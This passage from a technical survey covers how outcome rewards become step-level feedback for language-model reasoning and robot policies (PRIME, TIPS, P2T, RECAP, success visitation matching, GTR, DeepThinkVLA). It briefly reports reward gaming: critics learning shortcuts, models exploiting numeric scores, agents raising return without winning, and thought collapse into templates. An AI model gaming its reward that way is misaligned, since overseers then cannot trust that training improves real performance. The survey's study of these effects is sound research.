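where E is the average over completions by the fixed copy. So qₜ is a kind of expected final score given the text so far, which makes it a value. The score of one token, qₜ − qₜ₋₁, is a change in value, like a TD error. The exponential tilts the average towards the best completions, so for a given final score qₜ lies between the ordinary mean, which the soft label estimates, and the maximum, which the hard label estimates.

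The proof is an identity that holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones. As with Nikulkov's reward model, the expectation is of the critic's *own* final score, so any error in that score carries over to the token scores. The sum also starts at q₀ = 0 for every question, so the critic can't represent one question as harder than another.

Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each. In best-of-N selection across three solution-writing models, their best version chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for *Math-Shepherd* trained on the same data. The version with the classifier loss reached 48.4% and used about 1/39 as much computation as *Math-Shepherd*. Picking at random would have given about 39%. The original model's own probabilities gave 45.8% without any reward training, so training accounts for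 less than half of the improvement over chance.

Choosing between complete solutions is also easier than finding the wrong step in one. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained this kind of critic on 197,000 solutions for *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, and it scored only 41.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench.

### Updating the critic during training

Since the implicit critic learns from final answers alone, it can keep learning while the policy changes. Cui and colleagues use this in a method called PRIME. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per question and a program checks the answers. The critic scores every token, then takes a training step on the same checked solutions. The advantage of token t has two parts:

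Aₜ = (token scores from t to the end, less a baseline) + (result − average result of the other attempts)

The baseline is the average token score in the other attempts at the same question. The policy then updates on these advantages, and the next round begins.

The critic and its fixed reference start as identical copies of the policy. They give every token the same probability at first, so every token scores zero and the policy learns from results alone. Later, if there is no discounting, the scores from token t onwards add up to r(y) − qₜ₋₁, the critic's final score minus its prediction just before token t. This is the λ = 1 case of generalised advantage estimation, so a later mistake can still lower the score of a good reasoning step.

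After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. When Cui and colleagues froze the critic, it started out accurate but became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed, while the updated version improved. A critic trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions did worse than one that began with no training. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra solutions, which came from other models, were too unlike what the policy wrote.

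### Finding the step that broke the chain

The implicit critic adds up its token scores, so many slightly good tokens can outweigh one terrible one. Mathematics doesn't work like that, since a single false step usually spoils the answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use the same mathematics that describes how long a machine runs before it breaks. Their *conditional reward model* predicts h(t), the probability that step t takes the solution into a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the solution is still sound after t steps is

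S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the score of a step is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t)) = log S(t) − log S(t − 1)

If a solution has four steps with h values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1, the chance that it is still sound after each step falls to 0.95, 0.90, 0.36 and 0.32. The step scores, which can never be above zero, are −0.05, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.11, so the third step receives most of the penalty.

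For a correct solution, training raises S at the last step. For a wrong one, it lowers S there and raises the predicted probability that the break came at the labelled position. These labels come from the *Math-Shepherd* data, so the method needs no human labels but still requires completions to be generated. A small model answered 63.0% of competition problems correctly when the critic guided its beam search, with 100 samples per problem. The best of the four rival critics reached 58.8%, and an implicit critic reached 47.5%.

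Zhang and colleagues derive their step score from the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues, with log S as the potential. The theorem's guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of a solution, but log S isn't. The step scores add up to log S(T), where T is the last step, so a policy that learns from them alone maximises the critic's final estimate of its success, even if that estimate is wrong.

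Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, don't use the position labels. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. Their critic outputs pₜ, the probability that the text up to step t contains an error. It combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and is trained to make that prediction match whether the final answer was correct. Learning about the parts from a label for the whole is called *multiple instance learning*. Pathologists face a similar problem when they know that a tissue slide contains a tumour but not where.

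The obvious way to combine the numbers is to take the largest, but this failed. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so its number alone is enough to predict the result. The critic learned to judge the finished solution and gave the same meaningless value to everything before it. Jia and colleagues use a weighted average instead:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes with a higher error probability get more weight, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the plain average is 0.45. The prediction is 0.57 with α = 1 and 0.78 with α = 0.2, which is close to the maximum of 0.8.

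Every prefix keeps some weight, so early steps still count in the critic's training. Training mainly raises the error probabilities that were already high when an answer is wrong, and lowers all of them when it is right. The step "Call the original price p" appears in both right and wrong solutions, so its error probability should settle low. The step "p = 0.8 × 40" appears almost only in wrong solutions, so its error probability should end up high. The critic thus learns to assign credit and recognise errors at the same time.

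Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the average loss is lowest when the critic labels every prefix correctly. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often correct prefixes appear in wrong solutions than in right ones. A problem that the policy never solves violates this assumption, because even correct first steps appear only in failed solutions. When success is very rare, the critic cannot distinguish those steps from mistakes.

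On ProcessBench, a critic trained this way scored 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method that learned from outcomes, 32.5 for an implicit critic and 27.8 for *Math-Shepherd*. Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts, so the result depended on a few human step labels.

Another experiment used human step labels to decide whether each training solution was sound, so a lucky answer no longer counted as a success. The critic was still trained on only one label per solution, yet it almost matched a critic trained on every step label. This suggests that lucky answers cause much of the remaining error, although the experiment also used a different model and different solutions.

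### A critic that reasons before it judges

In *Thinking-Induced Process Supervision* (TIPS), a method from Fan and colleagues, a language model critic reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The critic earns a reward of 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and nothing checks its step labels. GRPO trains the critic and gives every token of its critique the same credit.

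The critic therefore has a credit assignment problem of its own. Fan and colleagues expect training to solve it, because careful examination of the steps will more often lead to the right verdict. In one example, a solution to a problem about zero raised to a huge power cited the rule that a positive number to the power of 0 equals 1. The critic identified the confusion between base and exponent, marked the step as wrong, and rejected the answer.

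They support this with an inequality from information theory. Let Y be the true step labels, D the true result, R what the network has computed from the solution before it writes anything, and Z the reasoning it writes. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning adds about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the result at first reading. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the critic's error rate Pₑ, and the third is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the step labels were known. With 0.9 bits of initial uncertainty, an error rate of 10% (0.47 bits) and 0.1 bits of remaining uncertainty, the reasoning must add at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

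A yes-or-no result holds at most one bit, so this lower bound cannot exceed one bit. Identifying the first mistake in a ten-step solution, or stating that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The inequality therefore shows that the reasoning must contain some information about the steps, but not that it contains enough to find the exact step. It also doesn't guarantee that the critic's written labels agree with its reasoning.

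The results were much better than the bound requires. With 3,200 training solutions, a four-billion-parameter model went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. Its high starting score means it could already find many errors, and training made it more reliable at finding them. The written reasoning was essential, since training a related model added 13.9 points with reasoning and 0.7 when the model had to output the labels directly.

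The trained critic got better at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing solutions. When it picked one of eight, 73.3% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.8% before training. Its accuracy in finding the first error also improved less for agents that use tools, rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. These agents often fail because they leave out something they needed to do, so there may be no wrong step to find.

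Training on the result can also reward a shortcut. An older seven-billion-parameter model quickly got better at predicting whether answers were correct, but the accuracy of its step labels peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and the critiques start to get shorter, which requires no reference labels for the steps.

### Dividing a step's score among its tokens

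A single step may contain hundreds of tokens, and most PRMs give them all the same score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide that score further without training another critic. Their method, *Process-to-Token* (P2T), asks how much an existing PRM's score R would change if one token were blank:

Iᵢ = R(text) − R(text with token i blanked out)

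As the blank they use a padding token, which almost never occurs inside a solution. Testing every token separately would mean running the PRM hundreds of times, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e_blank)

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the PRM, and ∇R describes how the score responds to small changes in those numbers. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for all the tokens in a step. Each token's share of the influence is wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ|Iⱼ|, and its reward is

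R_s + ηwᵢR_s

where R_s is the score of the whole step and η is 0.5. If the faulty line about the coat scores −0.6 and the multiplication sign has 70% of the influence, that token receives −0.81. A token with 10% receives −0.63. P2T adds these rewards to the advantage from GRPO.

GRPO with outcome rewards, starting from a seven-billion-parameter model, reached an average of 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Giving every token its step's score raised this to 50.6%, and P2T raised it to 53.8%. The last gain is surprisingly large, because in a step of 100 tokens, P2T distributes only about 0.5% of the total reward unequally. Wu and colleagues ignore whether a token pushed the score up or down, so a token that improved a bad step receives an extra penalty. A version that accounted for direction did worse, at 52.6%, possibly because its positive and negative parts didn't balance.

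The choice of process reward model (PRM) mattered about as much as how credit was divided among tokens. With a weaker PRM, P2T reached only 50.0%. P2T uses the gradient to find the tokens that most affect the PRM's score, so if the PRM marks the wrong step as faulty, P2T will select tokens within that step.

### What each method needs

Every method in the table uses at least one language model as a critic. "Restarts" means continuing several times from the middle of the same solution, which is easy with text because the model only has to reread the same words.

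| Method | Restarts | Labels | Other models needed | Main computing cost | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting completions, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Final answers | A completer | About 80 completions per ten-step solution | Whether a completer can still succeed from here |
| Process advantage verifier, Setlur and colleagues | Yes | Final answers | A prover | Completions by the prover | Change in the prover's chance of success |
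| Implicit rewards, Yuan and colleagues | No | Final answers | A fixed reference copy | Running two models for each score | Change in the critic's expected final score |
| PRIME, Cui and colleagues | No | Final answers to new attempts | A fixed reference copy | Updating the critic in every round | The same, under a critic that keeps learning |
| Conditional reward model, Zhang and colleagues | Yes, to make the labels | Final answers and the first error | A completer, to make the labels | Completions, unless labels already exist | Log of the chance that this step doesn't break a sound solution |
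| Learnable credit, Jia and colleagues | No | Final answers | None | Ordinary training of one critic | Probability that the text so far contains an error |
| TIPS, Fan and colleagues | No | Final answers | None | A long written critique for each solution | The critic's written verdict on the step |
| P2T, Wu and colleagues | No | None beyond those behind the PRM | An existing PRM | One forward and one backward pass per step | The step's score, increased for influential tokens |

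## How does a robot's success or failure become feedback during the task?

A language model can restart a solution from any line, but restarting a robot halfway through making an espresso would require someone to return the arms, the loose coffee grounds and the half-full cup to the same positions, dozens of times. Tsao and colleagues therefore rule out methods that count completions from each point. Such methods would also be too slow. *Math-Shepherd* needs about 80 completions for a ten-step solution. If each took 200 seconds, the time limit for the espresso task below, scoring one attempt would take more than four hours.

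Chance also makes each result less informative, since the same grip may hold a cup once and drop it the next time. Small errors grow too. Physical Intelligence explains that a policy that imitates people may put its gripper slightly off target, which leaves it in a situation unlike its training data, where a larger mistake is more likely. The robot gets one noisy result per attempt, so a critic has to combine the results of many attempts that passed through similar situations.

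### A critic trained on every past attempt

Physical Intelligence trained π\*0.6, its espresso-making model, with a method called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). The company published it in November 2025 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that label:

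- −1 for every step before the end
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- −C at the end of a failed attempt, where C is a large number

In a successful attempt, the rewards still to come add up to minus the number of steps left. The value of a situation is therefore low if the robot usually needs many steps to finish from there, and lower still if it often fails. Physical Intelligence rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0, using the longest attempt at each task, so that one critic can handle tasks of very different lengths.

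The critic is a vision-language network, smaller than the policy, that receives the camera images and the instruction. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, it then trains on all the attempts so far, including failures and attempts by older versions of the policy. It learns from Monte Carlo targets to predict a probability distribution over 201 possible values, and V is the mean of that distribution.

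Physical Intelligence acknowledges that temporal-difference learning might produce a better critic, but found this approach simple and very reliable. With this approach, the critic's predictions reflect the mixture of people and old policies that produced the data, not just the current policy.

The advantage of a movement compares the critic's predictions before and after it:

Aₜ = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(sₜ₊N) − V(sₜ)

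This is a TD error computed over N steps instead of one. Physical Intelligence uses N = 50 when training on a particular task. The arms receive 50 commands per second, so this covers one second if each step is one command.

Take the badly angled portafilter grasp that later spoils the insertion. Suppose that, before the grasp, the critic expects 3,000 more steps. Leaving out the rescaling, three possible grasps would score as follows:

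| Grasp | Value before | Value 50 steps later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3,000 | −2,950 | 0 |
| Straight and unusually quick | −3,000 | −2,900 | +50 |
| At the wrong angle | −3,000 | −3,600 | −650 |

The bad grasp gets its −650 before the portafilter is near the machine. The critic can predict the trouble because, in earlier attempts, similar images came before slow or failed insertions. When the insertion goes badly, the prediction is already low, so the insertion gets less of the blame. This only works if the cameras show the angle of the handle. If the gripper hid that angle, the prediction would fall during the insertion, and the wrong movement would get the blame.

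Physical Intelligence's plots show the critic working as intended in several attempts. Its prediction drops when an arm crumples a folded shirt and rises again as the robot recovers. In another attempt, it drops when the robot tips over a water filter in a refrigerator. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the prediction drops at the movement that caused the problem.

### Marking movements as better than usual

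The policy gradient that trains language models needs the probability of each token. π\*0.6 produces its movements by gradually turning random noise into a motion, a technique called *flow matching*, which doesn't give a convenient formula for a movement's probability. RECAP avoids this problem by giving the policy the critic's evaluation as an input. During training, the input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if a movement's advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, each paired with its marker. When the robot performs a task, its input always contains the positive marker, so it no longer needs the critic.

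The threshold defines what counts as better than usual. Physical Intelligence generally set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts was positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% was positive.

Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

P(movement | positive) = P(movement) × P(positive | movement) / P(positive)

Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight in 60% of attempts and at an angle in 40%. The marker is positive for half of the straight grasps and a tenth of the angled ones, or 0.30 + 0.04 = 34% of all grasps. Of these, 0.30/0.34, or 88%, are straight. A robot that imitates only the grasps marked positive will therefore grasp straight 88% of the time instead of 60%. Squaring the ratio of the new probability to the old one would strengthen the effect, giving 97% here. But Physical Intelligence found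 that high settings could make the movements too aggressive, and relied mainly on the threshold.

In theory, if the advantages are correct, a policy that shifts towards positive movements in this way can't do worse than the one that produced the data. But if the critic mistakenly scores the angled grasp higher, the robot will learn from the marker to use it. The marker also discards the size of the advantage, so a disastrous movement gets the same label as a slightly slow one.

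When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator can take over by remote control and show it how to recover. RECAP always marks these corrections as positive, whatever the critic predicts. They help with large mistakes and with solutions that the robot is unlikely to find by itself, but they are less useful for making it faster. On the T-shirt task, the robot became nearly as fast as the people who had provided the training data, which made corrections difficult, so Physical Intelligence used none.

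After each round of attempts, the critic and the policy train again on the enlarged dataset. Both start from their general pretrained versions rather than the versions from the previous round, to prevent errors from building up.

### What the robot learned from practice

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on a robot with two arms. *Throughput* is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
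|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round for two rounds | Over 90% success, 50% higher throughput |
| Folding varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
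| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with corrections per round, for two rounds | About 90% success at folding and labelling, throughput doubled |

The baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before practice. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

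In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. Physical Intelligence describes this as learning without human corrections, but an appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

The marker itself appears to matter. Physical Intelligence used the same attempts and critic to train policies for T-shirts and shorts with two other methods, and neither improved much on the model trained from demonstrations. One was a version of PPO. The other, *advantage-weighted regression*, imitates movements more strongly the higher their advantage, and produced a fairly reliable but slow robot. Results also got worse when RECAP trained without the robot's own attempts, using only the demonstrations and corrections.

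It is less clear how much the step-by-step credit contributed, because none of these comparisons replaced the critic with only the final result, for example by marking every movement in a successful attempt as positive. RECAP also depends on people to judge the results, reset the scene and correct mistakes.

### Comparing successes with failures

Tsao and colleagues do compare a dense reward with the bare result. Their method, *success visitation matching*, rewards the robot for doing what it did in earlier successes and penalises it for what it did in earlier failures. Let w⁺(s, a) be the share of successful attempts in which the robot was in situation s and made movement a at a given step, and w⁻(s, a) the same share for failed attempts. The reward is

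r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ × clip(log [w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)])

where r_out is the outcome reward. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose the cup robot has succeeded in 10 attempts and failed in 20:

| Movement | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | w⁺/w⁻ | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its arm | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0 |
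| Grips the handle | 6 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 4 | +1.4 |
| Grips the rim | 1 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Pulls at a drawer | 0 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 0 | −∞, clipped to −β |

The ratio is the factor by which a movement changes the odds of success. Overall, the odds are 10 to 20, or 1 to 2. Among attempts where the robot gripped the handle, they are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is four times as high.

The table also shows why failures are useful. Raising the arm occurs in every success, so a reward based on successes alone would encourage it. The failures show that raising the arm makes no difference. To test whether failures help, Tsao and colleagues replaced some of them with successful attempts. The more they replaced, the more slowly the robot learned.

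Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so counting isn't practical. Tsao and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell moments in successful attempts from moments in failed ones. When trained on equal numbers of both, the classifier has an ideal output of f = w⁺/(w⁺ + w⁻), so f/(1 − f) equals w⁺/w⁻, the ratio used in the reward. Each attempt adds one success or failure to the data, and the classifier and policy keep training.

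A classifier trained on attempts sampled in proportion to how often they occur estimates the ordinary probability of success, which is closer to a standard value function. Equal sampling worked only slightly better on average in one set of seven simulated tasks, but the robot needed it to improve effectively on three of them.

### When the bonus is safe

Unlike the rewards in potential-based shaping, these bonuses aren't differences in potential, so they don't cancel. A robot that lingers in a promising position can collect the bonus repeatedly, as the simulated bicycle collected rewards by riding in circles. Tsao and colleagues nevertheless prove that, under certain conditions, every policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the chance of success. The proof assumes that a movement always has the same effect in the same situation, although the starting position may vary, and that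 the ratio comes from counts for each time step.

An attempt has a fixed maximum length. Call a situation *lost* if nothing the robot does from there can still lead to success in time. No past success can have passed through a lost situation, so w⁺ is zero, and every remaining step gets the lowest possible bonus, −λβ. If the situation isn't lost, the robot can still succeed and earn 1, and no step on the way can have a bonus below −λβ. With k steps left, the totals are:

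- lost: −λβk
- not lost: at least 1 − λβk

A robot that enters a lost situation therefore always earns at least 1 less reward than the best it could have earned, so an optimal policy avoids such situations. If time runs out before the robot has succeeded, it is in a lost situation by definition. Under an optimal policy, the robot may delay finishing to collect bonuses, but it must still finish the task.

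This argument fails when a movement's effect depends on chance. Suppose that bumping the cupboard opens the door one time in twenty, and the only recorded bump happened to work. The bump then appears only in successes, so it gets the maximum bonus. This would be harmless if movements had fixed effects, because a bump that worked once would always work. On a real cupboard, though, the bonus could make bumping more attractive than a careful method that succeeds 90% of the time. Further attempts would add failed bumps to the data and lower the bonus, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will recover. It also doesn't directly cover a neural network that estimates the ratio from images.

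### Results in simulation and on a real arm

In most of the experiments, a pretrained policy already succeeded some of the time, and reinforcement learning improved it. One algorithm chose the random noise from which the policy generated its movements, and another added a small correction to each movement. The experiments compared success visitation matching with alternatives that included the outcome reward alone, a bonus for unfamiliar situations, and a version of the method that took its successful examples only from attempts made before training.

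On 16 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, the starting policy succeeded between 1% and 55% of the time. With success visitation matching, both algorithms averaged more than 80% success in each of the three kitchens. The algorithm that corrected movements either needed at most half as many samples as the alternatives or reached a much higher success rate. On three RoboCasa tasks, in which a simulated robot moves objects from a counter into a cabinet, success rose to about 90%, while the alternatives brought no improvement.

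Tsao and colleagues also used a real WidowX arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer, and cover a knife with a cloth. The arm succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on all three tasks with the method, but failed to learn the first two with the outcome reward alone. Each measurement used 20 attempts, so a rate of 80% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points. The real world isn't deterministic, so the method can work outside the theorem's conditions.

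The largest policy in these tests was π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters. On four simulated tasks, its success rate rose from 10–30% to 90% in about half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone.

The bonus doesn't help much until the robot has succeeded at least once, because w⁺ is zero everywhere before then. Tsao and colleagues began each LIBERO experiment with 20 attempts by the pretrained policy. If that policy succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is only about 18%. On two simpler simulated tasks, where the robot started from scratch, 200 successful human demonstrations provided the initial successes. On those tasks, the method did about as well as an older one that simply rewards the robot for resembling the demonstrations.

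### Estimating progress from video

A critic that already recognises progress could give feedback before the robot's first success. Large vision-language models have learned about everyday tasks from images and text, so researchers have tried using them to judge how far a robot has got. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro thirty frames from a video of a robot and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to produce steadily rising numbers, even if the robot was doing badly. They therefore shuffled all the frames except the first, so that the model had to judge each frame by what it showed. They call this method Generative Value Learning (GVL).

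The scores were checked by comparing the frames' ranking by progress with their true order. On 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, mostly human demonstrations, the two usually matched well without any robot training. A good match shows that the model can put the stages of a task in order, but not that it can spot the one movement that will cause a failure later.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for this job instead. Their critic, VLAC, receives two images and the instruction, and estimates how much closer the second image is to the goal. The training labels come from the clock:

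progress from frame i to frame i + Δt = Δt / (T − i)

where T is the length of the video. In a 30-second video, going from second 10 to second 15 counts as 5/20, or 25% of the remaining task. Showing the frames in reverse gives negative progress. Pairs of nearly identical frames get zero, as do some pairs with the wrong instruction. The data included over 3,000 hours of videos of people and 1,200 hours of robot recordings. Using these scores as rewards, a robot improved from about 30% to about 90% success on four real tasks within 200 attempts. With human help during training, it reached up to 100%.

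Progress labels of this kind assume that each video shows a successful and efficient attempt. RECAP's critic learns nearly the same thing from such videos, since it predicts the time remaining. But RECAP also trains its critic on the robot's failures, which it needs to recognise the bad espresso grasp. A robot holding the portafilter at a slight angle looks further along than one that hasn't picked it up, so a critic trained only on successful attempts may reward the mistake. Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic-VLA*, call learned progress estimates inherently noisy. When they use VLAC, they divide a task into smaller goals and give more weight to those the robot still often fails.

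Tsao and colleagues also tested GVL in their LIBERO experiments, using a newer Gemini model and giving the rate of predicted progress as a bonus. Success visitation matching learned much faster than GVL and reached a higher final success rate. Because of GVL's cost, they tested it with only one of the two learning algorithms, and they never tested it on the real arm. They also didn't compare against VLAC or any other critic trained on robot videos, so the result is evidence against using a general-purpose model without such training, and weaker evidence about progress estimates in general.

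### Feedback on movements, not on reasoning

All these critics evaluate the robot's camera images or its arm movements. Like the outcome reward, they can't distinguish between two trains of thought that lead to the same movements.

π\*0.6 does write a short piece of text before it moves, naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". But RECAP places the advantage marker after this text and before the movement, so that it affects only the movement. If the robot decides to fetch the cup when it should first lock the portafilter into the machine, RECAP can mark the reach for the cup as worse than usual, but the marker does nothing to make the mistaken subtask less likely.

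## Can success in the physical world teach the reasoning that precedes action?

RECAP adjusts a robot's movements but not the reasoning that precedes them. An obvious alternative is to reward the reasoning too whenever the task succeeds. Researchers have tried this mainly in games and simulations, because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can be dangerous. In some of these attempts, the reasoning got worse.

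### Thought collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, trained a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to play a card game called 24 points. The model sees a picture of four playing cards and has to build a formula that uses all of them and equals 24. On each turn it writes a thought and then adds one number or operator. A correct formula earns 10 points, and an illegal move or a wrong formula costs 1. Nothing scores the thoughts themselves. The training algorithm, PPO, treats the thought and the move as a single action:

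log π = w × (log-probability of the thought) + (log-probability of the move)

The weight w stops the long thought from outweighing the short move. When a turn goes well, both become more likely.

As training went on, the model began to write "I should append '10' to the current formula" whatever cards were in the picture, and then played a 10. Wei and colleagues call this *thought collapse*. The model solved 3.0% of games before reinforcement learning and 2.5% afterwards. A 13-billion-parameter model collapsed the same way, and doubling the length of training didn't help. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent picks commands such as "open drawer 1", the average success rate was 6% before reinforcement learning and at best 4% during it.

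The same training worked in three simpler card games, which usually take no more than five moves. The success rate rose from 59.5% to 90.5% in one game and by 9 and 15 percentage points in the other two. So rewards for results can be enough when attempts are short and success is common.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) offers an explanation for a closely related failure in language model agents. When nearly all attempts earn the same reward, the task provides only a weak training signal. Training also includes terms that keep the model close to its original version or keep its wording varied, and these apply at full strength whatever the reward or the input. As a result, the reasoning drifts towards a template. A model that wins 3% of its card games is in this position because it loses almost every one.

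These templates can be hard to notice, because the wording may still vary. *RAGEN-2* therefore uses an estimate of the mutual information between the input X and the thought Z:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the overall variety of thoughts, in bits, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains once the input is known. If a model picks one of four stock phrases at random, both quantities are 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. If it instead uses a different phrase for each of four equally common situations, H(Z | X) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits.

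### Why a correction helped and a score didn't

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the collapse by adding another vision-language model's rating of the agent's output to the reward. The average return rose, but the agent didn't win more games. This is possible because the return also includes penalties, which an agent can reduce by making fewer illegal moves.

Their own method, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to correct the agent's thoughts instead of rating them. GPT-4o takes the picture and the agent's thought, checks whether the agent read the cards correctly and reasoned soundly, and writes a corrected version. The agent learns to imitate the corrected thoughts while PPO trains its moves. This raised its success rate to 17.5%.

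Suppose the cards are 4, 6, 8 and 6, the formula so far is "4 +", and the agent writes that it should append 10. A rating of zero makes that thought less likely but doesn't indicate what to write instead. If all the agent's thoughts are wrong, ratings can only rank the mistakes. A correction such as "the four cards add up to 24, so append 6" gives the agent a target for every word, including words it would almost never have tried. A sentence can also hold far more information than a rating on a ten-point scale, which holds at most 3.3 bits. Wei and colleagues add that large models are good at exploiting a numerical score.

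The corrections also had to be right. GPT-4o solved only 2.5% of games alone, so the researchers let it call a program that finds valid formulas, which raised its success to 13.5%. When they took the program away, GPT-4o's corrections no longer helped the agent. Much of the knowledge in the corrected thoughts therefore came from a program that could already solve the game rather than from the agent's own results.

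Imitating corrected thoughts without reinforcement learning gave 11.0%, so reinforcement learning added the last 6.5 points and let the agent outperform the model that corrected it. But when Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the corrections, progress stalled and the reasoning began to collapse again. GTR also ended hopeless games early and rewarded correctly formatted answers, so the corrections may not explain the whole improvement over plain PPO. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), a follow-up, points out that the method is slow and expensive because it needs a larger outside model at every step.

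### One score for thoughts and movements

In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more success with rewards for results alone. Their robot model first imitated demonstrations in which every frame came with a short written thought. It then practised in simulation using GRPO, with a reward for completing the task and a small one for correctly formatted text. All thought and movement tokens in an attempt received the same advantage. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a model that can also zoom in on parts of its camera image.

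Yin and colleagues trained a second version that never wrote thoughts. The average success rates on the simulated LIBERO tasks were:

| Training | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The thoughts raised success by 4.1 points before the model had learned from its own successes, but by only 3.2 points afterwards. LIBERO left little room for improvement. On RoboTwin 2.0, a harder set of simulated tasks for two arms, reinforcement learning raised success from 52.5% to 59.3%.

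A more demanding test limited how far the simulated robot's joints could move, so that the same plan required different movements. Yin and colleagues ran it with the thoughts in place and with the thoughts hidden behind placeholder text:

| Training | Thoughts visible | Thoughts hidden | Cost of hiding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.8% | 60.5% | 4.3 points |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 68.8% | 3.8 points |
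| Gain from reinforcement learning | 7.8 points | 8.3 points | |

They conclude that the model's thoughts began to guide its actions only after reinforcement learning, partly because, before that training, the joint limits hurt its performance about as much as that of an older model without reasoning. In the table, however, hiding the thoughts lowered performance by about the same amount before and after reinforcement learning, so the model improved just as much with its thoughts hidden. Most of what it learned from success therefore seems to be how to turn images and instructions into movements, although writing thoughts may have helped it learn those movements.

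It is hard to conclude more because a success rewards the thoughts and the movements equally. The thoughts were also quite simple. In a sample of 1,000, nearly all mentioned a relevant object and its position, but only 38% explicitly connected the goal or the scene to the next step.

None of this practice took place on a physical robot. Yin and colleagues ran the model on real arms after training it only by imitation, and it succeeded in 45% of attempts at three tasks. They considered reinforcement learning on the hardware unsafe because it would involve many failed grasps and collisions.

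### Does the robot follow its written thoughts?

Success or failure at a task can't teach a robot to reason better if its reasoning doesn't affect its movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepThinkVLA's thoughts affect its actions by replacing the names of objects in its instruction, its thoughts, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated attempts in each condition.

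The experiments used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that share one scene, so that the camera image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do.

| Instruction | Thoughts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
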